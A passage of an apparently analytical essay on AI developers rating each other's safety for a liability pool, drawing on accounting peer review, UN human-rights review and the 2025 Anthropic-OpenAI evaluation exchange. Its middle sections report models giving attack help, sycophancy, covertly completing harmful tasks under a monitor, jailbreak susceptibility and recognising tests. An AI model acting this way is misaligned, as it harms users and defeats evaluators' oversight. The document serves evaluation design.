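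The details fit other explanations at least as well as a favour from one large firm to another. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) gives the overseers' account. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced that it would restate four years of accounts. Deloitte then extended the review to Andersen's Houston office, which had led the Enron audit, and to the kinds of transaction involved in the restatement. It did not examine the Enron audits, because the profession's standards normally excluded any audit that was subject to a lawsuit. The board's staff spent about 700 hours watching the review and agreed with Deloitte's verdict. The staff weren't Andersen's competitors, though the profession funded the board, and its chairman had been an Andersen partner until 1981.

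A rule that kept reviewers away from disputed audits may explain Deloitte's clean verdict on Andersen without any leniency. If Deloitte was lenient, it might have been hoping for Andersen to choose it again three years later, and not for a lenient score in return. An AI developer that chose its own raters would give them the same incentive to be lenient.

Reports on the other large firms are mixed. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002) summarizes a Wall Street Journal story about an unpublished report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies. The staff thought that reviews of the five largest firms often contained major mistakes, and that the final assessments often ignored them. But CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations when it reviewed KPMG, and mentions a letter that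 called the results the worst from a large firm's review in 15 years. Both accounts are third-hand, but the second suggests that a big firm could be hard on a close rival.

The formal verdicts were gentler. In the Public Oversight Board's last report, all three reviews of the five largest firms ended in a pass. In a fourth, Ernst & Young gave a qualified verdict on McGladrey & Pullen, a much smaller national firm, after problems at practices McGladrey had recently acquired. Four reviews are too few to show that the largest firms protected each other.

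There is better evidence that competing audit firms acted together to protect themselves from their overseers. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The Public Oversight Board began planning special reviews of whether other large firms had the same problem. That May, the profession's section for auditors of public companies refused to pay for them. The firms agreed to narrower reviews, but by January 2002 the board still lacked documents it had requested the previous July, and it never carried out the reviews. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, adds that the profession also declined to follow an expert panel's recommendation to make the board the client of peer reviews.

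### How much the accountants' reviews were worth

Only 41 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox studied ended in one of the two unfavourable verdicts, "modified" or "adverse". That figure alone could reflect either lenient reviewers or good firms. But in another 507 reviews, the reviewers passed the firm and disclosed at least one significant weakness, so less than half of all reviews were completely clean. Hilary and Lennox also read the firms' response letters and found none that disputed the findings.

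Clients treated the reports as informative. In the year after a clean report, the number of public companies that a firm audited rose by 3.5% on average. It fell by 0.3% after a pass with weaknesses, and by 6.8% after an unfavourable verdict. Most firms neither gained nor lost clients. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the reports and client changes in the year before publication, which suggests that clients did not already know which auditors were bad. Clients also responded only to weaknesses that they could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean reports were less likely to have audited accounts that the SEC later penalized as misleading, although the SEC may have used the reports to decide whom to investigate.

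Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, studied the actual quality of a firm's audits rather than clients' perceptions of the firm, and again found the reviews informative.

Reports can be both lenient and informative. If every reviewer raised every verdict by the same amount, clients could still tell better firms from worse ones, just as premiums in the pool stay the same when every developer has a partner. Hilary and Lennox show that the reviewers' ranking of firms had some value, but they say little about whether the standard was high enough, and they caution that reviewers may have missed serious problems.

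Their most useful result for a pool of AI developers is that firms got more favourable reports from reviewers that did not compete with them. Two firms counted as competitors if they had offices within 50 miles of each other or were both national firms. There was no independent measure of what each firm deserved, so non-competitors may have been lenient, or competitors may have been harsh or known better where to look. Firms that reviewed others also received better reports themselves, perhaps because better firms did more of the reviewing. But a general courtesy among reviewers would produce the same pattern, even where two firms are forbidden to review each other.

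Half the firms in the sample had 25 employees or fewer, and only seven were national firms. Hilary and Lennox left Andersen out because Deloitte completed its review as the Enron scandal was unfolding. The results for clients hold without the national firms, which is reassuring about the system as a whole. So most of the evidence comes from small firms with hundreds of possible reviewers, while a group of six frontier developers looks more like the few national firms.

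Before this research appeared, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's own inspectors took over the reviews of public-company auditors in 2004, while firms that audit only private companies continued to review each other. The PCAOB speech *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession* describes the change as a move from negotiated oversight of self-regulation to statutory oversight independent of the profession. Lennox and Pittman found that the new inspectors used the old peer-review reports to pick out weaker firms for their first round of inspections, which suggests that the reports had some value.

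### States that review each other's human rights

Governments rate each other's human rights records in the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008. Every few years each member state presents its record, and any other state can publicly recommend changes, which the reviewed state may accept or merely note. Because every state both reviews and is reviewed, a government that goes easy on an ally can hope for the same treatment later.

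Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun (2022), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that states tend to use these recommendations to press their adversaries on subjects that threaten a government's hold on power, such as political freedoms and physical abuse by the authorities. With friends they favour safer subjects. A state can thus make many recommendations to an ally, and appear to take the review seriously, without embarrassing it.

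In a pool, A could do B a similar favour without giving a false score. It could spend most of its time on the quality of B's published safety policies, where B does well, and little on whether B can contain its unreleased models. B's 9 would be an honest score on criteria that A had chosen to favour B. The same repeated-game arithmetic applies, but a designer who looked only for unusually high scores would have trouble telling the favour from diligent work.

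The comparison has limits. Favouritism toward allies does not prove that states trade lenient reviews, because allies have many other reasons to be polite, including trade and military cooperation, and some may sincerely think that their friends' records are better. Recommendations also carry no penalty, and with almost 200 states taking part, no single reviewer has as much influence as a rater who supplies half of a developer's score.

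### Are the developers hostages of each other?

One argument from the nuclear industry is that rivals with a shared fate will not go easy on each other for long. Joseph Rees made it the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, utility executives concluded that the worst-run plant could bring down the best-run one, because the public and the regulators would not distinguish between them. A utility that overlooked another's sloppiness was putting its own reactors at risk, so it had a reason to want strict reviews even though they would expose its own faults.

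AI developers are in a similar position, up to a point. Suppose a serious accident would cost the six developers $20 billion in total, shared equally, and each developer's $50 million repair, as in the earlier example, lowers the yearly chance of an accident by half a percentage point. Each repair is then worth $100 million a year to the industry, twice what it costs. If honest scores lead all six to make the repair, each pays $50 million and avoids $100 million in expected losses, so as a group they should want honest scores.

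A and B decide as a pair, not as a group of six. If they score each other honestly, each pays $50 million for its own repair, but the two repairs together save each of them only $33.3 million, and the rest of the savings goes to the other four. A and B are therefore better off trading 10s whatever the others do, and so is every other pair. This is free riding, and it would happen even though all six know that an accident would hurt them. For the shared danger to give a pair reason to score honestly, each repair would have to be worth more than $150 million to the industry, three times its cost. If the trade also lowers the pair's premiums, each repair would have to be worth even more. These figures leave out harm to people outside the industry, which the developers would bear only to the extent that courts or regulators made them.

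A large enough catastrophe would pass this test. If an accident could end the whole business, A might refuse to give B a false 10 however generous B had been. But A would have to believe that its own score affected the outcome. A developer racing B may also worry more about losing this year than about a disaster that may never come, a pressure that was weaker for utilities.

Rivals can also profit from each other's disasters. According to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms*, most of Andersen's former clients moved to one of the four remaining large firms, and only 13% went to smaller ones. Those four firms were also harmed, because the scandal that brought Andersen down ended the profession's right to regulate itself. If B had an accident that didn't lead to a general ban, A could expect to pick up many of B's customers, which would offset some of A's share of the damage.

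Secrecy weakens the argument further, because developers can discipline each other only if they can see what the others are doing. B will want to protect its trade secrets, and confidentiality rules could exclude its riskiest work from the review, much as the rules on litigation kept Deloitte away from the Enron audits. A could then give B a high score based on what B chose to show. If something went wrong later, it would be hard to prove that A had known the score was too high.

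A shared fate even gives raters a reason to conceal what they find, since a published 3 for B hurts the whole industry's reputation immediately, while the accident that B's safety problem could cause may never happen. A might privately press B to fix the problem and still give B an 8. That would be a good outcome if B fixed it, but the regulator would have no way to check. Keeping scores confidential would weaken this motive, but outsiders then couldn't notice if every score was an 8.

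## Fixing the tests and the scale before rating starts

Some states favour allies in human rights reviews through their choice of criteria, and a rater can hurt a rival in the same way. It may only need to decide how much each test counts. Suppose A believes that B deserves a 6 overall, with a 9 for its published safety policies and a 3 for how well it contains its unreleased models. If A gives containment three times the weight of policies, B gets a 4.5. If A reverses the weights, B gets a 7.5. Both component scores are honest, and A could defend either weighting. In the pool of six developers, with every other score at 6, B pays about $115.2 million if it gets the 4.5 and $83.9 million if it gets the 7.5. A pays about $6.3 million less under the harsher weighting than under the more lenient one.

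Besides setting weights, raters may decide how long a model can reason before it answers, which tools it has, whether its safety filters are on, and whether the written verdict leads with a strength or a weakness. A rater can use any of these choices to be lenient or harsh without saying anything false, so the obvious defence is to settle them before anyone knows who will rate whom.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025

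Rival developers have published one exchange of this kind. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side. Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

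The testers accessed the models through developer APIs. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. The findings therefore describe the models themselves, and users of ChatGPT or the Claude app might have seen different behaviour.

Anthropic mostly put the models into long simulated situations. An agent built on Claude played the user and invented the surroundings, and Claude then scored the conversations. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". But when their instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with things like improvised bombs or attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at secretly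 completing a harmful task while a monitor watched, though Anthropic attributed most of this gap to its own test software.

OpenAI's tests covered four subjects. The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In 13 scenarios that gave models an incentive to break rules or lie, each run 100 times, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of misconduct overall.

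### How the set-ups affected the results

Both companies disclosed choices that made the tests harder for one side.

| Choice | Whose models it probably disadvantaged |
|---|---|
| Anthropic used a text-only tool set-up that it had built for Claude | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI replayed attacks that its testers had found against its own models | OpenAI's |
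| OpenAI picked jailbreak questions from areas that its own policies prohibit | Anthropic's, where the two companies' policies differ |
| OpenAI left out a type of instruction that Claude lacks and that raised its own models' scores | OpenAI's |

The tool set-up visibly affected the tests. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often saying they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues thought this complicated the results on deception and self-preservation but mattered little for those on misuse and sycophancy. They also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work well with Anthropic's tools.

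OpenAI's automatic grader marked some acceptable answers as failures. In one test, a landlord asked how to keep out babies, old people and disabled people without breaking the law. Opus 4 advised him to use the same financial criteria for everyone and to follow the Fair Housing Act. The grader marked this as a failure, apparently because the model had redirected the request instead of bluntly refusing it. OpenAI found such errors for every model, but more for Claude. After reading many of the transcripts, its researchers concluded that grader errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against the two reasoning models on that test. A rater with money at stake could have skipped this manual check and made Claude look worse while reporting the grader's figures accurately.

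Which model scores better on factual questions can depend on the measure. When OpenAI asked for details about real people, the Claude models made very few false statements because they often declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. Claude would therefore rank higher if raters counted false statements, and o3 would rank higher if they counted correct answers. On a second set of questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for Claude and o3.

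Even an honest summary can change how a model is rated. Anthropic's opening summary describes o3 and o4-mini as at least as aligned as Anthropic's own models. The later discussion of its most labour-intensive tests groups o4-mini with the GPT models that did worse on many measures. A reader giving o4-mini a single score could reasonably pick quite different numbers depending on which passage they used.

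Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic prioritized broad impressions over precise comparisons. They warned that the absolute scores meant little because they depended on a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts". OpenAI also warned against sweeping claims, because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them.

### Why the exchange is weak evidence for a pool

A liability pool would need the single number that both companies declined to give, and it would attach money to that number. No money was at stake in the exchange, so neither company had much reason to shade its results. Both had volunteered, and they showed each other their findings before publication and released them on the same day, which gave each a reason to be polite. The reports are candid in places, but nobody outside the companies knows what either decided not to test or mention.

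Reputational stakes were also fairly low. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports came out, so criticism of GPT-4o hurt the company less than criticism of a new flagship would have. And a single round between two companies can't show what happens when they expect to rate each other every year.

The exchange shows that rivals' staff can do the technical work and will sometimes correct an error in a competitor's favour. Anthropic still expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its safety testing because it took so much organizing. It thought publishing test materials for others to run would scale better.

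### Attempts at a second exchange

In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, proposed that rival labs review frontier models before release, with government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he described a wider version in which five American developers and "three or four" Chinese ones would each run their own safety tests on all the others' models (ABC Color, *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*, 2026). With eight companies, that makes 56 sets of tests. Each rater would keep its discretion, but it would supply only one of the seven sets of results for each rival, compared with half the results in the six-developer pool. Musk admitted that competitors had not accepted the idea (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los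 modelos*).

Anthropic and OpenAI discussed a second exchange, but it seems not to have taken place. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement that would let each company test the other's commercial models but not keep the data. Mint treated the negotiations as current, as did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests the companies had come close and stopped. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that they abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons, but he was relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting.

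In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, none of them a rival developer. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's proposed deal with Anthropic covered only commercial models. For peer raters to judge how B contains its unreleased models, B would have to be persuaded to show a competitor far more than OpenAI or Anthropic has so far agreed to show.

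### When a developer's own model does the scoring

Frontier developers test models on thousands of long conversations, too many for people to read, so they use other models as judges. In a pool, A would probably use its own model to score B's. A's model might favour answers written in its own style, or answers that follow the safety policies A trained into it. Researchers call a judge's preference for its own outputs self-preference. Even if A's staff were honest, this bias could affect B's premium.

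The 2025 exchange offers only indirect evidence of how large the bias is. Bowman and colleagues hid the models' identities from the Claude judge, except in rare cases where a model named itself. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests, so the judge did not always put Claude first. In a later experiment with a different Claude model as both auditor and judge, o3 lost its advantage. The testing method also changed, so the new judge may not have caused the difference. Claude models did the scoring both times, and a judge from another developer might have ranked the models differently.

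OpenAI's grader errors suggest that hiding names isn't enough to prevent scoring mistakes, because a judge can misread Claude's way of declining a request without knowing that Claude wrote the answer.

A pool could measure self-preference directly by giving the same conversations to judges from two developers. Suppose A's judge scores A's model 7 and B's model 5, while B's judge gives both a 6. The judges disagree by two points about how far A is ahead, so at least one is wrong. If people who read a sample of the conversations put A one point ahead, each judge favors its own maker by a point. Designers should repeat the comparison for each type of test, because a judge that is fair about bomb-making instructions may be unfair about refusals. The comparisons take staff time, and if every judge misses the same problem, only the human readers could find it.

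### Choosing common tests

The pool should choose one set of tests, weights and run settings for everyone, and publish the weights before it assigns raters. A could then no longer choose whether B gets 4.5 or 7.5. If a committee of developers writes the rules, it could favour the safety methods that its most influential members already use. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that people still question the state of the science, and agreement on the rules will be hard to reach while they do.

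Small changes to a test can affect scores. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* says that Anthropic changed how it ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in nearly every release since Claude 3.7, and that it tested that model on only 489 of them. If a model solved 350 of the 500 tasks and failed the 11 omitted ones, leaving those out would raise its score from 70% to 71.6%. The essay's writer also wrote OpenAI's blog post on the test's faults, so the criticism comes from a competitor's side, but anyone can check the number of tasks used.

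Developers who know the tests in advance can prepare for them, and a model may learn those particular questions while remaining unsafe on slightly different ones. The usual answer is to keep some questions secret, but in peer rating A's staff would see them while rating B and could prepare A's own model for them. Neutral staff at the pool would therefore have to hold and run the secret questions. Even that may not be enough, since OpenAI found that the reasoning of both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes included remarks that a situation looked like a test.

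Replacing the questions every year limits how much developers can prepare, but makes scores from different years harder to compare. That matters little if premiums divide a fixed total, but a 7 must mean the same thing each year if premiums follow a fixed tariff or a regulator acts whenever a score falls below 7.

### Agreeing the settings

The developer under review should have a say in the settings, since it knows how to run its own model. OpenAI could have told Anthropic how to set up its tools and avoided many of the errors. But the developer will ask for whatever settings make it look safest, and may drag out the discussion. The pool can limit this by setting a deadline and choosing default settings, such as those the developer's paying customers get.

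Safety filters need a separate rule. Tests with filters on better show what customers can do with a product, while tests with filters off give some idea of what would happen if someone got around the filters or stole the model. A pool that pays for both kinds of harm should require both tests and set in advance how much each counts. This roughly doubles the testing, and B has to trust a competitor with a less protected version of its model.

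### Tying scores to evidence

An anchored scale describes the evidence required for each score. The thresholds in this example for resistance to misuse are invented, and a real pool would have to set them through trial runs.

| Score | Evidence from the common tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | Simple requests produce detailed harmful instructions |
| 4 | Simple requests fail, but known jailbreaks work in at least 10% of attempts |
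| 6 | Known jailbreaks work in 1% to 10% of attempts |
| 8 | Known jailbreaks work in under 1% of attempts |
| 10 | As for 8, and specialists with two weeks of access find no new jailbreak |

If each score is anchored to a percentage on a test, developer A can't give B a 5 in place of a deserved 6 and call it a judgment. A would have to misreport the percentage, which an outsider could check by repeating the test.

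The scale encourages developers to stop just past a threshold. A developer whose failure rate falls from 11% to 9% gains two points, while one that goes from 9% to 2% gains nothing. Narrower steps would help. The scale will also miss dangers that nobody thought of when writing it, so the pool could let a rater move the total by up to half a point if it explains why. This leaves some room for bias, because half a point off one of B's two scores would cost B about $5.2 million and save A about $1 million. A rater that finds a danger that warrants a larger deduction should be able to report it directly to the pool's staff.

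### Written reasons and a right of reply

Each rater should have to explain its score in writing, list every test it ran, and identify the transcripts it relied on. This makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient result. The explanation should also stay close to what the tests measured. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows how people use results from GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. A rater could similarly overstate a bad result by using one failed jailbreak test to condemn a rival's whole approach to safety.

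Written criticism creates legal risk. Ehsan quotes Musk as saying that a lab which released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability. This gives B a good reason to fix the problem, but also to avoid having the warning in writing. A may soften its wording if it expects B to do the same when rating A.

B should see the draft score and the reasons for it before the score becomes final, and have perhaps two weeks to point out mistakes. A reply would have been a good way to catch the landlord error. A should then decide whether to change the score, and the pool should keep both versions, B's reply, and A's explanation for any change. Replies should go through the pool's staff, because A and B could easily use a private conversation about a draft score to trade scores. The procedure delays every score, and the details in a reply can make it harder to keep A and B from identifying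 each other.

B must not be able to block the result. A chance to comment can easily become control over what gets published, as developers' dealings with independent evaluators in October 2026 show. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

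Trade secrets are a concern when the evaluator is a competitor, so B should be able to request redactions in anything the pool circulates or publishes. The pool's staff should still see the unredacted reasons, and a redaction should never change the score.

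## Setting premiums so that raters gain nothing from their own scores

Common tests limit how far A can move a score without misreporting the evidence, but under the proportional formula A still saves money whenever it marks a rival down. An impartial rule would remove that saving, because none of A's scores could change what A pays, whatever the other raters did.

The proportional formula fails this test because A's premium depends on its rivals' risk points, which A's scores help to set. Banning developers from rating themselves doesn't prevent this. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) notes the same problem among language models that grade each other's answers, where a model's grades for its competitors can affect its own rank even without self-ratings.

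Charging everyone $100 million would be impartial, but the scores would then have no effect on premiums. It is harder to make premiums depend on the scores and still collect the right amount.

### A fixed tariff and its reserve

The fixed tariff of $25 million per risk point is already impartial, because other developers decide A's points. But the pool may collect more or less than it needs. A reserve can absorb the differences, though a $600 million reserve would run out after two years in which everyone earned an 8.

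The money in the reserve must not return to A, whether as a dividend, a lower tariff or a payout if the pool closes. The pool could give its surpluses to an outside body, such as a fund for safety research. But if the members had to cover any shortfall, A would again gain by giving low scores.

The pool can return a surplus without letting raters gain from their own scores if it calculates each developer's refund as if that developer had rated nobody. Suppose A gives B a 2 and B's other rater, C, gives an honest 6. Without A's score, B would have 4 risk points and there would be no surplus, so A gets no refund. Without C's score, B would have 8 risk points and the surplus would be $100 million, so C gets a sixth of that, or $16.7 million. The other four developers each get a sixth of the actual $50 million surplus, or $8.3 million.

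The refunds add up to exactly $50 million. This always happens when the pool averages the scores, because leaving out A's score lowers B's risk points by as much as leaving out C's raises them. Surcharges can cover a shortfall in the same way. A still pays $100 million whatever score it gives B, and the pool collects its $600 million without drawing on a reserve.

The drawback is that premiums then depend on differences in risk points, not ratios. In a year when the other five developers have 5 risk points each, a developer with a perfect 10 would receive $4.2 million. The pool can rule out negative premiums by charging a flat fee and only $12 million per point, but the scores then affect premiums less. A developer that deserves a 3 when the other five deserve a 6 would then pay $130 million, compared with $155.6 million under the proportional formula.

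### Impartial division, and why three developers are too few

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, looked for a rule that keeps the ratios. In their model, partners divide a gain or a cost based on their opinions of each other. Each partner reports only how the others compare, for example that B should pay twice as much as C. The rule must be impartial, and the shares must add up to the whole. If some division fits all the reports, the rule must also respect that consensus by choosing it.

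With three developers, no rule can do all of this. A's report can't affect A's share, so the rule has to charge A what it would pay if it agreed with both of the others. Consensus then determines the share:

A's share = 1 ÷ (1 + B's risk relative to A's, according to C + C's risk relative to A's, according to B)

The rule sets B's and C's shares in the same way. Suppose three developers need to collect $600 million. B and C each report that the other two are equally risky, while A reports that B is twice as risky as C. The reports from B and C imply that all three are equally risky, so A pays a third, or $200 million. For B's share, the rule combines A's report with C's, which together put A and B at twice C's risk, so B pays two-fifths, or $240 million. For C's share, it combines A's report with B's, which together put B at twice the risk of each of the other two, so C pays a quarter, or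 $150 million. The total is $590 million, $10 million short of the target.

De Clippel and his colleagues prove that the three shares add up to less than the whole whenever the reports are inconsistent. This gives partners who are dividing a gain a reason to agree, because disagreement wastes money, but partners who are dividing a cost save money by disagreeing. If A reports that B is three times as risky as C, B reports that C is three times as risky as A, and C reports that A is three times as risky as B, each pays $138.5 million and the pool collects only $415.4 million. With more extreme reports, the three could bring the total as close to zero as they liked.

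Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have this problem if they formed a liability pool on their own. Scaling the shares up to reach $600 million wouldn't solve it, because rescaling breaks impartiality, as de Clippel and colleagues show. In the example, A's own report would raise its premium to $203.4 million.

The three companies would have to give up one of the requirements. Under the refund method, they give up proportional shares. Each company in a pool of three could pay $200 million, plus $30 million for every risk point above the average or minus $30 million for every point below it. The average used for each company leaves out the scores that company gave. If A gives B a 2 and every other score is 6, A pays $200 million, B pays $240 million and C pays $160 million, which adds up to exactly $600 million. But if A deserves an 8 and the others a 6, A has half as many risk points as each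 of the others and pays more than half as much, $160 million to their $220 million. The companies could instead let a reserve cover the shortfall, or admit a fourth member.

### The rule for four or more

With four developers, the pool can divide its $600 million into four parts of $150 million. For each part, a different developer pays the remainder, and the pool ignores that developer's reports. The other three pay first, according to this formula:

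share = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of the other three developers' risks relative to its own)

The pool averages the reports it has on each relative risk. Suppose A reports that B is twice as risky as C and twice as risky as D, while B, C and D each report that the other three are equally risky. When B pays the remainder, A and D can both compare B with C. Their reports of 2 and 1 average 1.5. The other relative risks in C's formula are 1, so C pays 1 ÷ 4.5 of the part, or $33.3 million.

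| Who pays the remainder | A pays | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $37.5m | $37.5m | $37.5m | $37.5m |
| B | $37.5m | $45.8m | $33.3m | $33.3m |
| C | $37.5m | $46.2m | $36.3m | $30.0m |
| D | $37.5m | $46.2m | $30.0m | $36.3m |
| Total | $150.0m | $175.6m | $137.2m | $137.2m |

A pays $150 million whatever it reports. In the part where A pays the remainder, the pool ignores A's reports, so they can't change how much the others leave for A to pay. In the other three parts, A's payment depends only on how the others compare A with everyone else.

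The rule works for four or more developers, and if the reports nearly agree on a division, the premiums come close to it. However, it needs more ratings than the six-developer example provides, because at least two other developers must be able to compare each pair. If six developers share the work evenly, each must rate at least four others. That means 24 scores a year instead of 12, and twice as many competitors seeing each developer's confidential material.

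A score of 10 is also a problem because it leaves a developer with no risk points, which makes some of the ratios infinite. De Clippel and colleagues sketch a version that allows zero shares, but capping scores at 9.5 would be simpler for a pool.

### Keeping raters and rated developers in separate groups

A simpler impartial rule puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in another. Each group pays $300 million, which its members divide in proportion to their risk points. Developers rate only members of the other group, so A's scores affect how much D, E and F each pay but not how much A pays. The pool always collects $600 million.

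Under this rule, premiums don't reflect differences in safety between the groups. If A, B and C all deserve a 3 while D, E and F all deserve an 8, all six pay $100 million each. Under the proportional formula, the careless three would pay $155.6 million each and the careful three $44.4 million each. The pool can't use the peer scores to adjust what each group pays, because A would then gain by giving the other group lower scores.

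Drawing new groups at random each year would spread the unfairness among the developers over time. The pool could also have all the developers rate each other, calculate the premiums for all ten possible splits into threes, and charge the average. If A deserves a 3 and the others a 6, A would pay $140 million and the others $92 million each. That is still less than A should pay, but no developer's premium would depend on which group it was drawn into.

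Splitting developers into groups also rules out some of the best-qualified raters. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) measure this loss in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* by how well the raters' expertise matches the work. They prove that a random split into two equal groups keeps, on average, at least half of the best possible match quality. In the worst case, if each piece of work has two raters, no split can keep more than 60%.

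The loss is usually smaller at an academic conference. In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried a split on 911 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with more than 2,400 possible reviewers, and the average match between reviewers and papers fell by about 11%. But splitting a pool of six developers in half leaves each with only three possible raters. If C is the only competitor that understands B's safety methods, a random split has a 40% chance of putting them in the same group, where C can't rate B.

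Xu and colleagues rank the papers in each group separately and then interleave the two rankings, which is like making each group pay a fixed amount. They show that this rarely puts a paper far out of place when a conference is large, because random groups of papers tend to be about equally good. With three developers in each group, one group would often be much safer than the other.

Regulators may instead use the ratings to choose, for instance, which developer gets a faster release. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) shows that an impartial way of choosing, in which a developer's own vote can't affect whether it wins, has to involve chance. Suppose A and B vote for each other and nobody else votes. A rule that picks one winner without using chance must leave out at least one of them, say B. If B then withdraws its vote for A, B is the only developer with any support, but the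 rule still can't pick B, because B's own vote would have changed the result for B. Alon and colleagues therefore divide the voters into groups at random and choose from each group using the other groups' votes. With two groups, the winners have at least a quarter as much support, on average, as the best possible choice.

According to *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013), no impartial method can guarantee more than half of the best possible result when there is only one winner. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) gets better results by giving the method an outside forecast of the most popular candidates. With many winners, the result is close to the best possible if the forecast is right, and is still guaranteed to reach about 63% of it if the forecast is wrong. But a regulator choosing among only six developers would pick few winners, and it may not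 want to tell the safest developer that it lost by chance.

### Medians and trimmed means

An impartial rule stops A from profiting from a false score, but the score can still hurt B. The pool can limit the harm by using the median, or middle score. If B has three raters, one false score can't move the median outside the range of the two honest scores. If the honest raters give B a 5 and a 7, A can bring the result down to 5 but no further. If the pool used the average, a 0 from A would bring it down to 4.

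A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three raters, that leaves the median. With two, trimming leaves no scores and the median is the same as the average, so the six-developer pool would need three raters for each developer, or 18 scores a year, for either method to protect against a single extreme score.

Using medians doesn't make the proportional formula impartial. If the honest raters give B a 5 and a 7, and A believes B deserves a 6, A can still save $4 million by giving a lower score. A pool should therefore combine medians with an impartial rule. The refunds described earlier then no longer add up exactly, so a reserve has to cover the difference. The rule for four or more developers also works with medians, as long as the pool doesn't take the lower of two middle reports, because that could make the shares add up to more than the whole.

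The median wastes some information from honest raters. If their errors follow a bell curve, the median of three scores has a typical error about 16% larger than their average does. More seriously, the median ignores a lone rater who is right. If A finds a real danger that the other two missed and gives B a 2, the pool treats that score exactly as it would treat a malicious one, so A would have to report the danger directly to the pool's staff.

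Two allies can control the median of three scores. If they give B a 10 and the honest rater gives it a 6, the median is 10, while the average is 8.7. Two dishonest raters out of five can't control the median, but they can still distort a trimmed mean that drops only the highest and lowest scores. If three raters honestly give a 6 and the other two falsely give a 2, the median is 6 and the trimmed mean is 4.7.

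### The market gain remains

Even if A's scores can't change its own premium, A may want B to pay more. How much A can gain by scoring B harshly depends on whether the pool's total is fixed. Under the plain tariff, a harsh score raises B's premium without lowering anyone else's. An impartial rule that always collects $600 million limits A, because A's scores can't change its own payment or the total its rivals pay. With separate groups, if A gives D a 2, D pays $28.6 million more and E and F each pay $14.3 million less. A gains little from this if it competes equally with all three, but it may still gain a lot if D is its closest competitor.

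Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study this motive when a planner gives one grant to a member of a group. The members all know which of them are needy, but the planner doesn't. Each member most wants the grant for itself, and otherwise hopes that a friend gets it and an enemy doesn't.

If the planner knows who is neutral toward whom, it can use only neutral members' reports about each person. No member then loses by being honest, and the grant always goes to someone needy, as long as every two members share at least one neutral acquaintance. A second rule uses reports from enemies, which works because a member who dislikes two people equally gains nothing by favouring one over the other. But Bloch and colleagues prove that if the planner doesn't know who the friends and enemies are, no rule can both make honesty every member's best choice and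 always pick someone needy when there is one.

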